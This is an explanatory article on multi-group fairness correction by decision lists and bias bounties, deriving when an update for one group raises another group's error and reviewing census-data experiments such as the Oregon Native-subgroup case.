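# Why a Group's Error Can Rise While Overall Error Falls in Step-by-Step Fairness Correction

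## Background: correcting a model one group at a time

Step-by-step fairness correction improves a prediction model that makes more mistakes than necessary on particular groups of people. Someone finds a group on which the current model does worse than it could and supplies a second model that does better there. The second model then makes the predictions for that group, while everyone else's predictions stay the same. The process repeats whenever someone finds another group to improve. Each step lowers the average error over the whole population, but it can also raise the error of another group that has not had its own correction.

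The method addresses a common problem with judging a model by its average error. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from images. If the aggressive cancers are also the rarer ones, a learning algorithm can reach high overall accuracy with its mistakes concentrated among the patients who most need treatment. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, points out that giving every group its own model stops working once people can belong to several groups at once, or once there are too many groups to list. For example, an elderly patient from a particular clinic could belong to two groups and so have two models, with no rule for choosing between them.

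### Groups, weights and errors

A group is any subset of people defined by their recorded features, such as women, people under 25, or women under 25 who work in retail. Formally, it is a function g that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The group weight μ is the share of the population that belongs to the group.

Groups may overlap, as they routinely do in census data. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) uses records of 196,966 New York residents and eleven groups: six by race, two by sex and three by age. Every resident belongs to three groups. The groups' weights range from 70 percent for white residents to 0.4 percent for those of two or more races.

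Each prediction by a model f has a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The overall error L(f) is the average loss over everyone, and the error on a group g, L(f, g), is the average loss over the members of g.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A model predicts whether each of 1,000 people earns more than $50,000 a year, and 200 of them are under 25. The model is wrong about 150 people, 60 of them under 25. Its overall error is 0.15. The under-25 group has weight 0.2 and a group error of 60/200, or 0.30, which is twice the overall error.

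In practice, nobody observes the whole population, so these quantities have to be estimated from a sample. The organiser uses a holdout set, which is kept out of training and used only to decide whether to accept an update. A model trained on forty people can fit those forty perfectly and still do badly on the next forty. Checking it on the holdout set distinguishes a real improvement from a lucky selection of cases.

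### The update rule

Two research teams arrived at nearly the same procedure independently. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth named theirs ListUpdate, and Tosh and Hsu named theirs Prepend. Both start from a current model f, a target group g and a new model h, and both build the next model f′ by one rule:

- if a person is in g, f′ predicts whatever h predicts;
- if a person is not in g, f′ predicts whatever f predicted.

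Repeating the rule produces a decision list, which is read from the newest group down. The rule does not retrain or average the models. Suppose the first update targets women and the second targets people under 25. If a person is under 25, the list uses the model that came with that group. Otherwise, if the person is a woman, it uses the women's model. Everyone else gets the original model. A 22-year-old woman therefore gets the women's model after the first update and the under-25 model after the second.

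The two procedures differ in where the pairs come from. Prepend searches a fixed collection of groups and reference models, picks the pair whose improvement most exceeds its group's tolerance, and stops when no pair's improvement exceeds that tolerance. ListUpdate accepts any group and any model from any source, so nobody has to list the groups beforehand.

### Certificates

A pair consisting of a group and a model that beats the current model on that group is a certificate. It proves that the current model has room for improvement, and it also supplies the improvement. Two numbers describe it. One is the group weight μ. The other is the improvement Δ, the amount by which the group error falls when h replaces f:

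Δ = L(f, g) − L(h, g)

In the invented example, suppose a new model is wrong about 40 of the 200 people under 25. Its error on the group is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the old model. The group and the new model together form a certificate with μ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.10.

A certificate must include a model that does better on the group, because a high error alone doesn't show that the error is avoidable. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry photographs, on which an image classifier may do badly because no model could do better. An update can also be accepted for a group whose error is already low. In a class exercise the researchers ran, one team obtained an accepted update for non-white people aged 17 to 24, a group whose error was 0.045 when the overall error was 0.170.

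### Why overall error must fall

The overall error is a weighted average of the error inside the target group and the error outside it:

L(f) = μ · L(f, g) + (1 − μ) · L(f, outside g)

The update leaves the second term exactly as it was, because people outside g keep their old predictions. In the first term, h takes the place of f:

L(f′) = μ · L(h, g) + (1 − μ) · L(f, outside g)

Subtracting one line from the other gives L(f) − L(f′) = μ · [L(f, g) − L(h, g)] = μΔ. If μ and Δ are only lower bounds on the group's weight and the improvement, the overall error drops by at least μΔ. In the example, the drop is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the overall error falls from 0.15 to 0.13, which means twenty fewer mistakes among 1,000 people.

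The same identity also appears in real data. The class exercise, held at the University of Pennsylvania in 2022, used census records. The successful team had fifteen updates accepted, five of which are shown here.

| Update | Target group | Weight μ | Improvement Δ | μ × Δ | Overall error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0.2796 |
| 1 | Men | 0.5238 | 0.1133 | 0.0593 | 0.2203 |
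| 2 | Women | 0.4762 | 0.1061 | 0.0505 | 0.1698 |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 0.0526 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 | 0.1696 |
| 4 | Over-30s working unpaid in a family business | 0.0021 | 0.0806 | 0.0002 | 0.1694 |
| 15 | People selected by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.0009 | 0.2400 | 0.0002 | 0.1668 |

Updates 3, 4 and 15 have almost the same effect on the overall error, but the improvement for the group each update targets ranges from a third of a percentage point to 24 points. The change in overall error doesn't reliably show how the error changes within a small group, even when that group is the target.

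### Why the process ends

Suppose the organiser accepts only updates that lower the overall error by at least a threshold ε. Error cannot go below zero, so a model that starts with an error of ℓ can receive at most ℓ/ε updates. Since ℓ is at most 1, this limit is never more than 1/ε. With a starting error of 0.28 and a threshold of 0.01, the process ends after at most 28 updates. Tosh and Hsu prove the same bound for Prepend by the same argument.

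When the organiser uses a holdout set to estimate μΔ, the bound is looser because the estimate is imperfect. Globus-Harris and colleagues accept a submission when its estimated μΔ is at least 3ε/4. They prove that, if the holdout set is large enough, then with high probability every accepted update has a true gain of at least ε/2 and every rejected one would have gained less than ε. The minimum gain of ε/2 raises the limit to 2/ε updates.

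Reusing one holdout set for many submissions is risky because people can tailor new submissions to earlier verdicts. The proof accounts for this by counting the possible sequences of verdicts, which are comparatively few when acceptances are rare. As a result, the required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it also grows with 1/ε³. For 1,000 submissions, a threshold ε of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 5.5 million records, far more than the New York data contain. This is a worst-case requirement. Smaller holdout sets may work well in practice, but the proof's guarantee does not cover them.

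### The multi-group guarantee

When the process stops because no acceptable certificate remains, the final model has a property that Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, had already defined in general form. One fixes a collection of groups and a reference class, meaning a set of models to serve as the standard of comparison. A model f satisfies the multi-group guarantee if, for every group g in the collection that is not too small,

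L(f, g) ≤ (lowest error on g of any model in the reference class) + ε

Each group has its own standard of comparison, since the best model for one group may be bad for another. If the groups are disjoint, using each group's best model for that group easily meets every standard, but meeting them all is harder when groups overlap.

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, give a small example. Groups A and B overlap, with a third of the population in A only, a third in both and a third in B only. The true answer is "yes" for half of the first third, two thirds of the second and none of the last. The reference class contains two models, "always yes" and "always no". "Always yes" is better for A, where 7 in 12 members are positive, and "always no" is better for B, where only 1 in 3 are. The recommendations therefore conflict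 for people in both groups. Predicting "yes" for everyone in A and "no" for the rest of B does at least as well in each group as the better reference model. A's error is 5/12, the same as under "always yes", and B's is 1/6, half its error under "always no". This combination is a short decision list with A at the top.

Globus-Harris and colleagues use a version of the guarantee in which the allowance is larger for smaller groups. If no listed certificate gains more than ε overall, then on each listed group the model is within ε/μ of the best reference model, where μ is the group's share of the population. With ε = 0.01, the allowance is 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.4 for a group that makes up 2.5% of it. For the New York residents of two or more races it is above 1, so the guarantee doesn't constrain the model on that group. The guarantee also depends on who drew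 up the lists. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that define a group, or fill the reference class with models that serve it badly.

The multi-group guarantee has a different aim from the better-known fairness rules that require equal error rates across groups. A model can satisfy those rules by making worse predictions for the group that was doing well, whereas the multi-group guarantee gives no reason to worsen anyone's predictions. It does allow large differences between groups, as long as each group's error is close to the lowest that the reference class can achieve for that group.

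Prepend and ListUpdate, which build decision lists, need about 1/ε³ training examples to reach the guarantee. Okoroafor later proved that about 1/ε² are enough and that no method can do with substantially fewer. However, the method that needs fewer examples requires a fixed class of groups at the outset, while ListUpdate can add a group that nobody had thought of when the model went into service.

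### Bias bounties, and why some groups wait

That flexibility matters because Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth designed their version for bias bounties. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, and a bias bounty applies the idea to unfair behaviour in AI systems. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, trace the proposal to 2018 and identify five programmes between 2021 and 2024, all time-limited contests run by American organisations. Twitter held the first, on its image-cropping tool, with human judges and $7,000 in prizes.

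The version built on ListUpdate does not require a panel of judges. Participants submit a group and a model, the organiser's software checks the pair on the holdout set, and accepted pairs are added to the decision list. Payment is proportional to the gain, μΔ. Because the gains cannot add up to more than the starting error, the organiser knows the maximum bill in advance. At $1,000 per percentage point, the organiser pays at most $28,000 for corrections to a model that starts with an error of 28 percent.

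Under these rules, the order of the corrections depends on which errors participants notice and which corrections pay. An improvement of one percentage point for half the population earns as much as an improvement of 25 points for a group with a weight of 0.02. A group whose weight is below the acceptance threshold can never qualify, since Δ is at most 1. Twitter's contest had a similar bias because it gave more points for harms that affected more users. Kucenko and colleagues relay the criticism that this discourages people from looking for harms to smaller groups, such as trans people.

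The largest trial of the framework so far shows how unevenly participants can attend to different groups. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) had 45 student teams predict incomes in the Southern United States over slightly more than a month, with points for reducing the overall error of a shared model. Only eleven teams got any update into the model, and a single team made the first seven of the twenty updates. African Americans were specified in 39 percent of the submissions that used race to define a group, and women in 96 percent of those that used sex. The students were taking a course on algorithmic fairness and said they expected to find discrimination in pay, so another crowd would probably have chosen different groups. But any crowd will correct the model for some groups before others, and the groups it has not yet reached will meanwhile be subject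 to a model that is being changed to benefit other people.

The proof above does not protect those groups. It guarantees a lower error only for the target group and for the population as a whole. In the 2022 framework, Globus-Harris and colleagues add repairs that protect groups that have had their own update accepted, but not groups still waiting for one. In one of their experiments, on income data from Oregon, the Native subgroup's error rose significantly while it waited.

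## How an update for one group raises the error of another

An update for one group can raise the error of another only through the people who belong to both. Globus-Harris and colleagues attribute such rises to "arbitrary intersections" between groups but give no formula for the size of the rise. The derivation below is not theirs, but it applies the split from their proof that overall error falls to the members of an untargeted group.

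### The change in an untargeted group's error

Call the target group T and the untargeted group U. Their overlap, U∩T, contains everyone who belongs to both. Let Pr(T | U) be the share of U's members who also belong to T. Before the update, U's error is a weighted average over its members inside and outside T:

L(f, U) = Pr(T | U) · L(f, U∩T) + [1 − Pr(T | U)] · L(f, U outside T)

Within U, the update replaces the old model f with the new model h only in the overlap, so the second term stays the same:

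L(f′, U) = Pr(T | U) · L(h, U∩T) + [1 − Pr(T | U)] · L(f, U outside T)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change in U's error:

L(f′, U) − L(f, U) = Pr(T | U) · [L(h, U∩T) − L(f, U∩T)]

The update's certificate contains neither quantity on the right, because its improvement Δ is an average over all of T. An organiser can therefore accept the update without examining the overlap.

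What can happen to U depends on how the two groups lie:

- **U and T are disjoint.** Pr(T | U) is zero and U's error does not change. An update for people under 25 has no effect on the error of people over 60.
- **T lies inside U.** The overlap is the whole of T, where h improves on f by Δ. U's error must fall, by Pr(T | U) · Δ. A genuine improvement for women under 25 is also an improvement for women.
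- **U lies inside T.** Pr(T | U) is 1, and U's error changes by the full difference between h and f on U. That difference can have either sign, so an update for women can harm women under 25.
- **U and T partly overlap.** Only some of U's members get new predictions. U's error can again move either way, in proportion to their share.

Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, study collections in which any two groups are either disjoint or nested. They divide a population by race, then each race by sex, then each of those groups by age. A group's error can then rise only when the update targets a larger group that contains it. When groups are defined separately by race, sex and age, a group's error is more likely to rise, because nearly every racial group partly overlaps every age group.

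### A worked example

In an invented population of 1,000 people, 300 are young and 50 are Native, including 20 who are both. (In the census data, "Native" covers Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.) An update targets the young.

| Part of the population | People | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, not Native | 280 | 84 | 56 |
| Young and Native | 20 | 4 | 9 |
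| Older and Native | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| All young people | 300 | 88 (29.3%) | 65 (21.7%) |
| All Native people | 50 | 13 (26%) | 18 (36%) |

The other 670 people keep their old predictions. The model makes 23 fewer mistakes in all, so overall error falls by 2.3 percentage points. The rise in the Native group's error follows from the identity. Two fifths of the group's members are young, and their error rises by 25 points, from 4 in 20 to 9 in 20. Two fifths of 25 is 10, so the group's error rises from 26 to 36 percent. If the Native group had already been introduced, whether a repair would undo this rise would depend on the acceptance threshold.

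The update would pass even if h were wrong about all twenty young Native people. Errors among the young would still fall from 88 to 76, and overall error by 1.2 points, while the Native group's error would reach 58 percent. Young Native people make up only a fifteenth of the target group, so even a large rise in their error barely affects its average. If they made up most of the target group, an accepted update could not harm them nearly as much.

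### Why the new model can do worse on the overlap

In the example, f uses the same recorded features as h but is wrong about only 20 percent of the young Native people, so a model can predict their incomes better than h does. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that the best possible predictor from a given set of features has the lowest error on every group at once. If h were that predictor, no group's error could rise, so a real rise always means that h's predictions on the overlap are worse than the best possible ones.

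Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to sort the causes. They split a group's error into three parts:

- noise, the error that remains even for the best predictor the features allow;
- bias, the error that arises when a class of models is too rigid to fit the group;
- variance, the error that comes from the accident of which examples the training data happen to contain.

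A more flexible class of models reduces bias, more training examples reduce variance, and only new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues mainly use this decomposition to compare different groups under one model, but it also works for comparing two models on one overlap. Since f and h predict for the same people from the same features, noise cannot account for the difference between their errors, though the noise terms cancel exactly only for squared error. With right-or-wrong losses, the formula weights noise by how often a model agrees with the best prediction. That leaves bias and variance, so the two possible remedies are a richer model class and more data.

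**The group is a small part of the training data.** The model h is trained on the young and minimises its average error over them. Of the 300 young people, 20 are Native, so an extra point of error among them raises that average only as much as a fourteenth of a point among the other 280. But Native people are nearly 7 percent of the young and 5 percent of the whole population, so they make up slightly more of h's training data than they would if it were trained on everyone. Their small share therefore cannot explain on its own why h does worse on them than f.

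A small share of the training data doesn't always hurt a group, either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them further on image and text datasets of a fixed size. They varied one group's share of the data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. On chest X-rays, the model was as accurate for older patients when the further training included none of them as when it included only them. But on images of skin lesions, accuracy for one source of images was almost 10 percent lower when the further training left that source out.

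Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation of the data. If the groups lie close together, training on one also helps the other. They prove a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes. Their experiments show a correlation, with preliminary evidence that the link is causal, but none used decision trees on census records. If the result carries over, extra examples of young Native people would help h only to the extent that young Native people differ from other young people in ways that matter for the prediction. A larger sample with the same mix of groups would not change their share.

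**The features may predict the outcome differently in each group.** Tosh and Hsu illustrate this with two heavily overlapping groups of points on a plane. A straight line separates positive from negative cases reasonably well in each group, but the best line runs in a different direction for each. In the income example, long working hours might best predict a high income for most young people, while occupation might be the better predictor for young Native people. A simple model of young people would then rely on hours for everyone in that age group, including Native people.

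This is bias, and more data of the same kind would only make h more likely to use the wrong rule for the overlap. A richer model class could remove the bias by using hours for some people and occupation for others. Such a model can always identify a person's groups, because recorded features define them. Deng and Hsu's experiments on twelve census datasets fit this account. The simplest models, decision trees that apply at most two tests to each person, gained most from group-specific corrections, and models that combine many trees gained least. This suggests that flexible models already fit many groups separately, so later updates would have less to correct and fewer chances to raise a group's error. However, Deng and Hsu measured the gains, not the increases in group error along the way.

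**A depth-limited tree can run out of splits before it separates a small group.** A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, or splits, and a depth limit caps the number of questions it can ask about any one person. The usual training method is greedy. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) describes it as trying every possible split at each point and keeping the one that best separates the outcomes among the people who have reached that point. The method may pass over a question that would separate the outcomes among twenty young Native people in favor of questions that help with the other 280, and the tree may reach its limit before it asks the first one. A deeper tree would fix this by allowing more questions, which more data would not do.

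Globus-Harris and colleagues used trees of depth 10 in their census experiments and trained each one only on members of its target group. Such a tree can have up to 1,024 endpoints. The Oregon data contain 5,041 young people. About 4,000 of them would have been available for training, or roughly four per endpoint in a full tree. A single branch can still reach the depth limit and need more splits while others stop early. But with so few people per endpoint, a shortage of examples seems more likely there than a shortage of splits, and a deeper tree would make that shortage worse.

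**The new model has fewer examples to learn from.** If f was trained on everyone and h only on the young, both had the same twenty young Native people in their training data. What h lacks is the other 700 people, including the thirty older Native people, who may be the most informative about the overlap. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula that separates these two sources of information:

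group error ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number of training examples, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. For young Native people, n_g is 20 under both models, but n falls from 1,000 to 300. If q were one half, the middle term would grow by about 83 percent. This is only an illustration, because the formula applies above a minimum group size and 20 people may be too few.

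More data fixes this problem, while a richer model class would tend to make it worse. Deng and Hsu describe a choice between a model for a large group, which may miss patterns particular to a smaller group within it, and a model for the small group, which is trained on fewer examples. When they predicted incomes in California, Prepend often used the models for the smallest groups and did worse on new data than a method that kept the broader models unless a narrower one was clearly better. When they predicted employment in the same state, both methods mostly used the narrow models and did about equally well, so the effect of having fewer examples depends on the task.

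In the New York experiment by Globus-Harris and colleagues, the later repairs for the Native, Black and "some other race" groups went back to the version of the list produced by the update for older people. That version was more accurate for each of the three groups than a tree trained only on that group's members. If a tree trained only on Black New Yorkers can be less accurate for them than a combination of models trained mostly on other people, a tree trained on young people can certainly be less accurate than an earlier model for the few young people in a small racial group.

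### Several updates in a row

Applying the identity to each update and adding the results gives the total change in U's error after k updates. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the target groups, h₁, h₂ and so on for the new models, and fᵢ₋₁ for the model just before update i:

L(f_k, U) − L(f₀, U) = Σᵢ Pr(Tᵢ | U) · [L(hᵢ, U∩Tᵢ) − L(fᵢ₋₁, U∩Tᵢ)]

Suppose that 18 of the 30 older Native people in the example are middle-aged, and that the model is wrong about 5 of them. An update for middle-aged people then raises the number of errors among these 18 to 8, but removes many more errors among other middle-aged people. The Native group's errors rise from 18 to 21, and its error rate from 36 to 42 percent. Together, the two updates raised the group's error rate by 16 percentage points, although each lowered the overall error.

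Because nobody is both young and middle-aged, the second update cannot reverse the harm done by the first. The Oregon experiment had the same structure, and error rose after the updates for these two age groups. When target groups overlap, a later update replaces some of the earlier predictions and may reduce the harm or add to it.

As overall error falls, the upper limit on U's error falls too. U's mistakes count toward the overall error, so its error can never exceed the overall error divided by its weight. For a group that makes up half the population, an overall error of 13 percent implies a group error of at most 26 percent. For a group with a weight of 5 percent, the limit has no effect until the overall error drops below 5 percent.

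### Why the order matters

The newest update takes precedence, so the order of updates determines which model is used for people in more than one group. Starting again from the example before any update, we can add a model for Native people that is wrong about 3 of the 20 young members and 6 of the 30 older ones. If the update for the young comes first and the one for Native people second, the Native group's error rises from 26 percent to 36 and then falls to 18, and the young finish at 19.7 percent. In the opposite order, without repairs, the Native group's error falls to 18 percent and then rises to 30, and the young finish at 21.7 percent. Both groups end with lower error when the Native model is added last, because it is more accurate for young Native people than the model for the young.

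Tosh and Hsu prove that no rule for choosing the order always works if it uses only the sizes of the groups and each model's error on each group. Their example has three equally common kinds of people, A, B and C. Group 1 consists of A and B, and group 2 of A and C. There are two models, one for each group, and each is wrong for half of its own group and seven eighths of the other. Tosh and Hsu construct two populations that share all these figures but differ in the models' errors on each kind of person. In one population, model 1 is wrong for three quarters of A and model 2 for all of A. In the other, these two figures are swapped.

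The example can be treated as an update in which everyone starts with model 1 and group 2 then gets its own model. In both populations, group 2's error falls from 7/8 to 1/2 and the overall error falls by 1/4, so the two certificates are identical. But group 1's error rises from 1/2 to 5/8 in one population and falls from 1/2 to 3/8 in the other. Only the error on the overlap between the groups distinguishes the two cases, and the group-level figures leave it out.

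Order also mattered in real data. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran their New York employment experiment twice with repairs, changing only the order in which they introduced the eleven groups. The updates for men and for women passed the check in one run and failed in the other. The final overall errors differed by 0.04 percentage points, but the final errors for Black residents differed by 6.5 points and those for middle-aged residents by 4.5. The researchers describe the two outcomes as quite similar, which is true of the overall error, but 6.5 points is a substantial difference for a group of 24,000 people.

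### Why a high starting error makes a rise less likely

The error on the overlap can rise only if h makes more errors there than f did. If f had been wrong about 10 of the 20 young Native people instead of 4, h, with its 9 errors, would have lowered the Native group's error. Globus-Harris and colleagues explain that most groups in their experiments improved even before their own updates because even a model designed for other people can easily improve on a poor starting model. This also fits their finding that groups often needed repairs after they had been introduced, since by then the model was doing well on them and a change was more likely to make it worse.

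Whether an update for one group raises another group's error depends on the error among the members they share, which can differ from the other group's average. In the example, the Native group starts with an error of 26 percent, which combines 30 percent among its older members with 20 percent among its young members. The update affects only the young members.

The starting model matters for the same reason. In the census experiments, Globus-Harris and colleagues deliberately began with a very simple model, a decision tree with a single split, so most groups could gain a lot from almost any update. For the later student competition, they started from a model with relatively low error. A company that opened a well-trained model to outside corrections would be in a similar position, and groups not targeted by an update would have more to lose because more of their predictions would already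 be accurate.

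## Observed cases in census data

The arithmetic shows that an update for one group can raise another group's error, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The published evidence comes mainly from experiments by Globus-Harris and colleagues in 2022 and from a student competition they ran a year later. Both used Folktables, a software package that turns American census survey data into prediction tasks.

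### The 2022 experiments

The researchers chose four tasks from the 2018 survey, each in a different state: employment in New York, income in Oregon, public health insurance coverage in Texas and travel time to work in Florida. They used the same eleven groups for every task, kept 20 percent of the records as the holdout set and trained on the rest. Each experiment began with the single-split tree. They then took the groups in some order and tried a depth-10 tree for each. If the tree lowered the group's error on the holdout set, they accepted it and repaired any introduced group that the update had harmed. Otherwise they rejected the tree.

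They then plotted each group's error after every round, using a dashed line before the group was introduced and a solid line afterwards. They measured what they call test error on the same 20 percent of records they used to decide which updates to accept. Once a group is introduced, the repairs prevent its error from rising on those records, so the solid lines do not rise. Before then, nothing prevents an increase, so the dashed lines show what happens to untargeted groups.

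Globus-Harris and colleagues report that the dashed lines generally fell or stayed level, which they attribute to the weak starting model. However, the plots leave out every group whose tree failed the check, and those groups remained untargeted to the end. In one of the New York runs, seven groups had an update accepted and four did not. The first of the seven had no updates before its own, the second had one, and so on up to six for the last, for a total of 21. Each of the other four groups was untargeted during all seven updates, which adds 28 cases that the plot omits. In that run, the plotted lines therefore cover only 21 of the 49 cases in which an untargeted group's error could have risen.

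Probably few of the missing lines would show large rises in error. A tree trained on a group's own members fails the check only if the current model is already at least as accurate for that group. But the model could still be less accurate for the group than it was two rounds earlier, or become less accurate in a later round.

### The Oregon case

Globus-Harris and colleagues name one exception, the Oregon income task, where the test error of the Native subgroup "increases significantly" at rounds 3 and 4, when the updates for young and middle-aged people enter the model. They give no figure for the rise, which appears only as a line in a plot, and report no statistical test. They introduce the case with "for example", so the plots may contain other rises that they do not mention.

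Of the 21,918 people in the Oregon data, 5,041 are young and 9,124 are middle-aged, together 65 percent. If Native Oregonians have a similar mix of ages, the two updates replaced the predictions for about two thirds of them. Since the older members kept their predictions, the group's error would then rise by ten percentage points only if the error among its young and middle-aged members rose by about 15 points on average.

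Oregon is also by far the smallest of the four datasets, with a ninth as many records as New York. The tree for young New Yorkers was trained on more than 54,000 people and the one for young Oregonians on about 4,000. If a shortage of training examples causes such rises, one would expect to see them first in Oregon. A single case can't establish that cause, but the training errors from the same run could help test it. If the Native group's error rose on the training records too, the new trees fitted even the Native people they were trained on badly. If it rose only on the holdout set, the trees had fitted a few Native people closely without learning anything that carried over to others.

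Globus-Harris and colleagues plot the training errors but discuss only the test error for this group. They note that the gap between training and test error was larger for smaller groups and tended to grow from round to round, though by the final rounds it was almost always below ten points.

The Native group eventually got its own update, because the plots show only groups with an accepted update and the Native line is among them. The group's own tree therefore beat the model that the young and middle-aged updates had produced. The researchers don't say whether this brought the group's error back below its level before round 3.

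### How many Native people the data contain

The size of the Native group affects how strong the Oregon case is as evidence, but the published table of group sizes probably has three of its headings in the wrong places. The columns below keep the printed headings.

| Task | Records | "Native" | "Other" | "Two or more races" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York employment | 196,966 | 10,964 (5.6%) | 5,646 (2.9%) | 829 (0.4%) |
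| Oregon income | 21,918 | 552 (2.5%) | 823 (3.8%) | 372 (1.7%) |
| Texas coverage | 98,927 | 6,660 (6.7%) | 2,555 (2.6%) | 795 (0.8%) |
| Florida travel time | 88,070 | 2,499 (2.8%) | 1,907 (2.2%) | 290 (0.3%) |

In every row, the six racial groups add up exactly to the total, so no one is missing or counted twice, but the labels are wrong. As printed, New York has more than twice Oregon's share of Native people and almost no one of mixed race, but people who report only a Native American or Pacific Islander race make up roughly 1 percent of New York's population.

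The figures become plausible in all four states if each heading moves by one place. The column headed "Native" would then hold people of some other race, "Other" would hold people of two or more races, and "Two or more races" would hold Native people. Oregon would have the largest Native share of the four states, at 1.7 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in New York. Globus-Harris and colleagues kept the same headings and counts in the conference version of the paper.

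On this reading, the Oregon data contain 372 Native people instead of 552, and Native people are the smallest group in the New York data. The Oregon holdout set would include about 74 Native people, compared with 110 under the printed heading. A ten-point rise in their error would mean seven or eight more mistakes, few enough that chance could account for some of the rise.

The plots may have the same labelling problem. If their legends are shifted in the same way, the line that rose in Oregon represents the 552 people in the "some other race" category. The plots would still show that an untargeted group's error rose, but it would be a different group.

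### Two orders in New York

The two New York runs differed only in the order of the groups. Run A began with people of "some other race", followed by young, Black and Native residents. The table shows which groups had an update accepted and how much the two runs' final errors differed. It uses the published labels, so the three racial groups whose labels are in doubt may be mixed up here too.

| Group | Accepted in run A | Accepted in run B | Difference in final error (points) |
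|---|---|---|---|
| White | no | yes | 1.6 |
| Black | yes | yes | 6.5 |
| Asian | no | yes | 2.3 |
| Native | yes | yes | 3.7 |
| Some other race | yes | yes | 2.0 |
| Two or more races | no | yes | 3.3 |
| Men | yes | no | 1.6 |
| Women | yes | no | 0.8 |
| Young | yes | yes | 4.0 |
| Middle-aged | no | yes | 4.5 |
| Old | yes | yes | 3.0 |
| Everyone | – | – | 0.04 |

The "accepted" columns follow the researchers' main text. The caption to their diagram of run A instead lists the rejected groups as Asian, middle-aged and "some other race". The main text is more likely to be right because it also describes the tree for "some other race" as part of the finished list.

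Whether a group had its own update accepted explains little about these differences. Black residents had one in both runs, yet their final errors differed the most between runs. Men and women had one only in run A, and their errors differed the least. A group's final error also depends on the other models in the list and on which of them its members are sent to. Globus-Harris and colleagues report the differences without a sign, so readers cannot tell which run was better for which group.

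The figures in the last column cannot all be correct. Everyone in the data is recorded as a man or a woman, so the difference in overall error must be the weighted average of the differences for men and women. Even if one group's error rose and the other's fell, differences of 1.6 and 0.8 points would put the overall errors at least 0.3 points apart, but the published figure is 0.04. The differences for the three age groups also conflict with that figure, since they imply a gap of at least about 0.9 points. The racial differences are consistent with it. The sizes of the differences are therefore only a rough guide, at least for sex and age, but the finding that the order changed which updates passed doesn't depend on them.

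### Correction without named groups

Another experiment in the 2022 paper shows what happens to demographic groups when no update is designed for them. An algorithm searched for the set of people and new predictions that would lower overall error most, instead of going through a list of groups. For each person, it estimated how much predicting "yes" or "no" would change the error compared with keeping the current prediction. The people whose predictions it would change became the target group. These groups are rarely simple to describe because they depend on two decision trees of depth 7.

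The researchers ran this search on the income task in thirteen states, using 2016 data, and it usually stopped after two to five rounds. They then compared its final errors with those of the group-by-group method for the eleven demographic groups in each state, making 143 comparisons. Group-by-group correction had lower error by an average of 1.8 percentage points, but the search had the lower average error for five groups: Black people, Native people, people of some other race, women and young people.

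A group left off the list of targets therefore doesn't necessarily end up much worse off, and on average Native people did slightly better without an update of their own. But these are only final errors, so they don't show whether a group's error rose and fell again along the way. The 2022 class exercise has a similar gap, because its published table gives each group's error only immediately before and after that group's own update.

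### The 2023 competition

*Diversified Ensembling* describes a student competition that Globus-Harris and colleagues held in 2023. The starting model was more accurate than the one in 2022 and used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The data held 485,906 records with 21 features each, all for people who earned between $0 and $100,000. The paper gives the number of teams as 45 in some places and 46 in others.

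The organisers used 70 percent of the records for training, 15 percent as a validation set to decide which updates to accept, and 15 percent as a test set that they consulted only afterwards. The test set gave a fresh check, which the 2022 experiments had lacked. After twenty updates, the final shared model had a test error of 17,010.49, slightly below the best single team's 17,012.32. The researchers call these figures squared errors, but the students' instructions refer to root mean squared error. That would make the typical error about $17,000, which is much more believable than the $130 it would be if the figures were squared errors.

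Some of the later accepted updates targeted everyone in the dataset. Globus-Harris and colleagues report that each of these updates triggered repairs. Each update therefore lowered the overall error but would have raised the error for at least one introduced group if the repairs had not been made.

This comes closest to a second observed case, and the initial model was already good. The repairs reversed the harm only for introduced groups, so an untargeted group that lost accuracy in the same update would have had no repair. But the introduced groups had already received models chosen to suit them, so they had more accuracy to lose than a typical untargeted group. The repairs show that whole-population updates can harm particular groups, but not how often they harm groups that haven't been introduced yet.

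**Group errors before and after introduction.** The researchers also plotted the error of each of the twenty accepted groups after every update, on both the validation set and the test set. Each group's line is dotted before the group is introduced and solid afterwards. On the validation set, no solid line rises. On the test set, the solid line rises slightly for group 1 and more clearly for group 20, with groups numbered in order of introduction. Group 1 made up less than 1 percent of the data and group 20 less than 0.1 percent, so the test set contained fewer than about 730 members of group 1 and 73 of group 20. The researchers attribute the rises to these small group sizes, since their guarantee is weaker for small groups.

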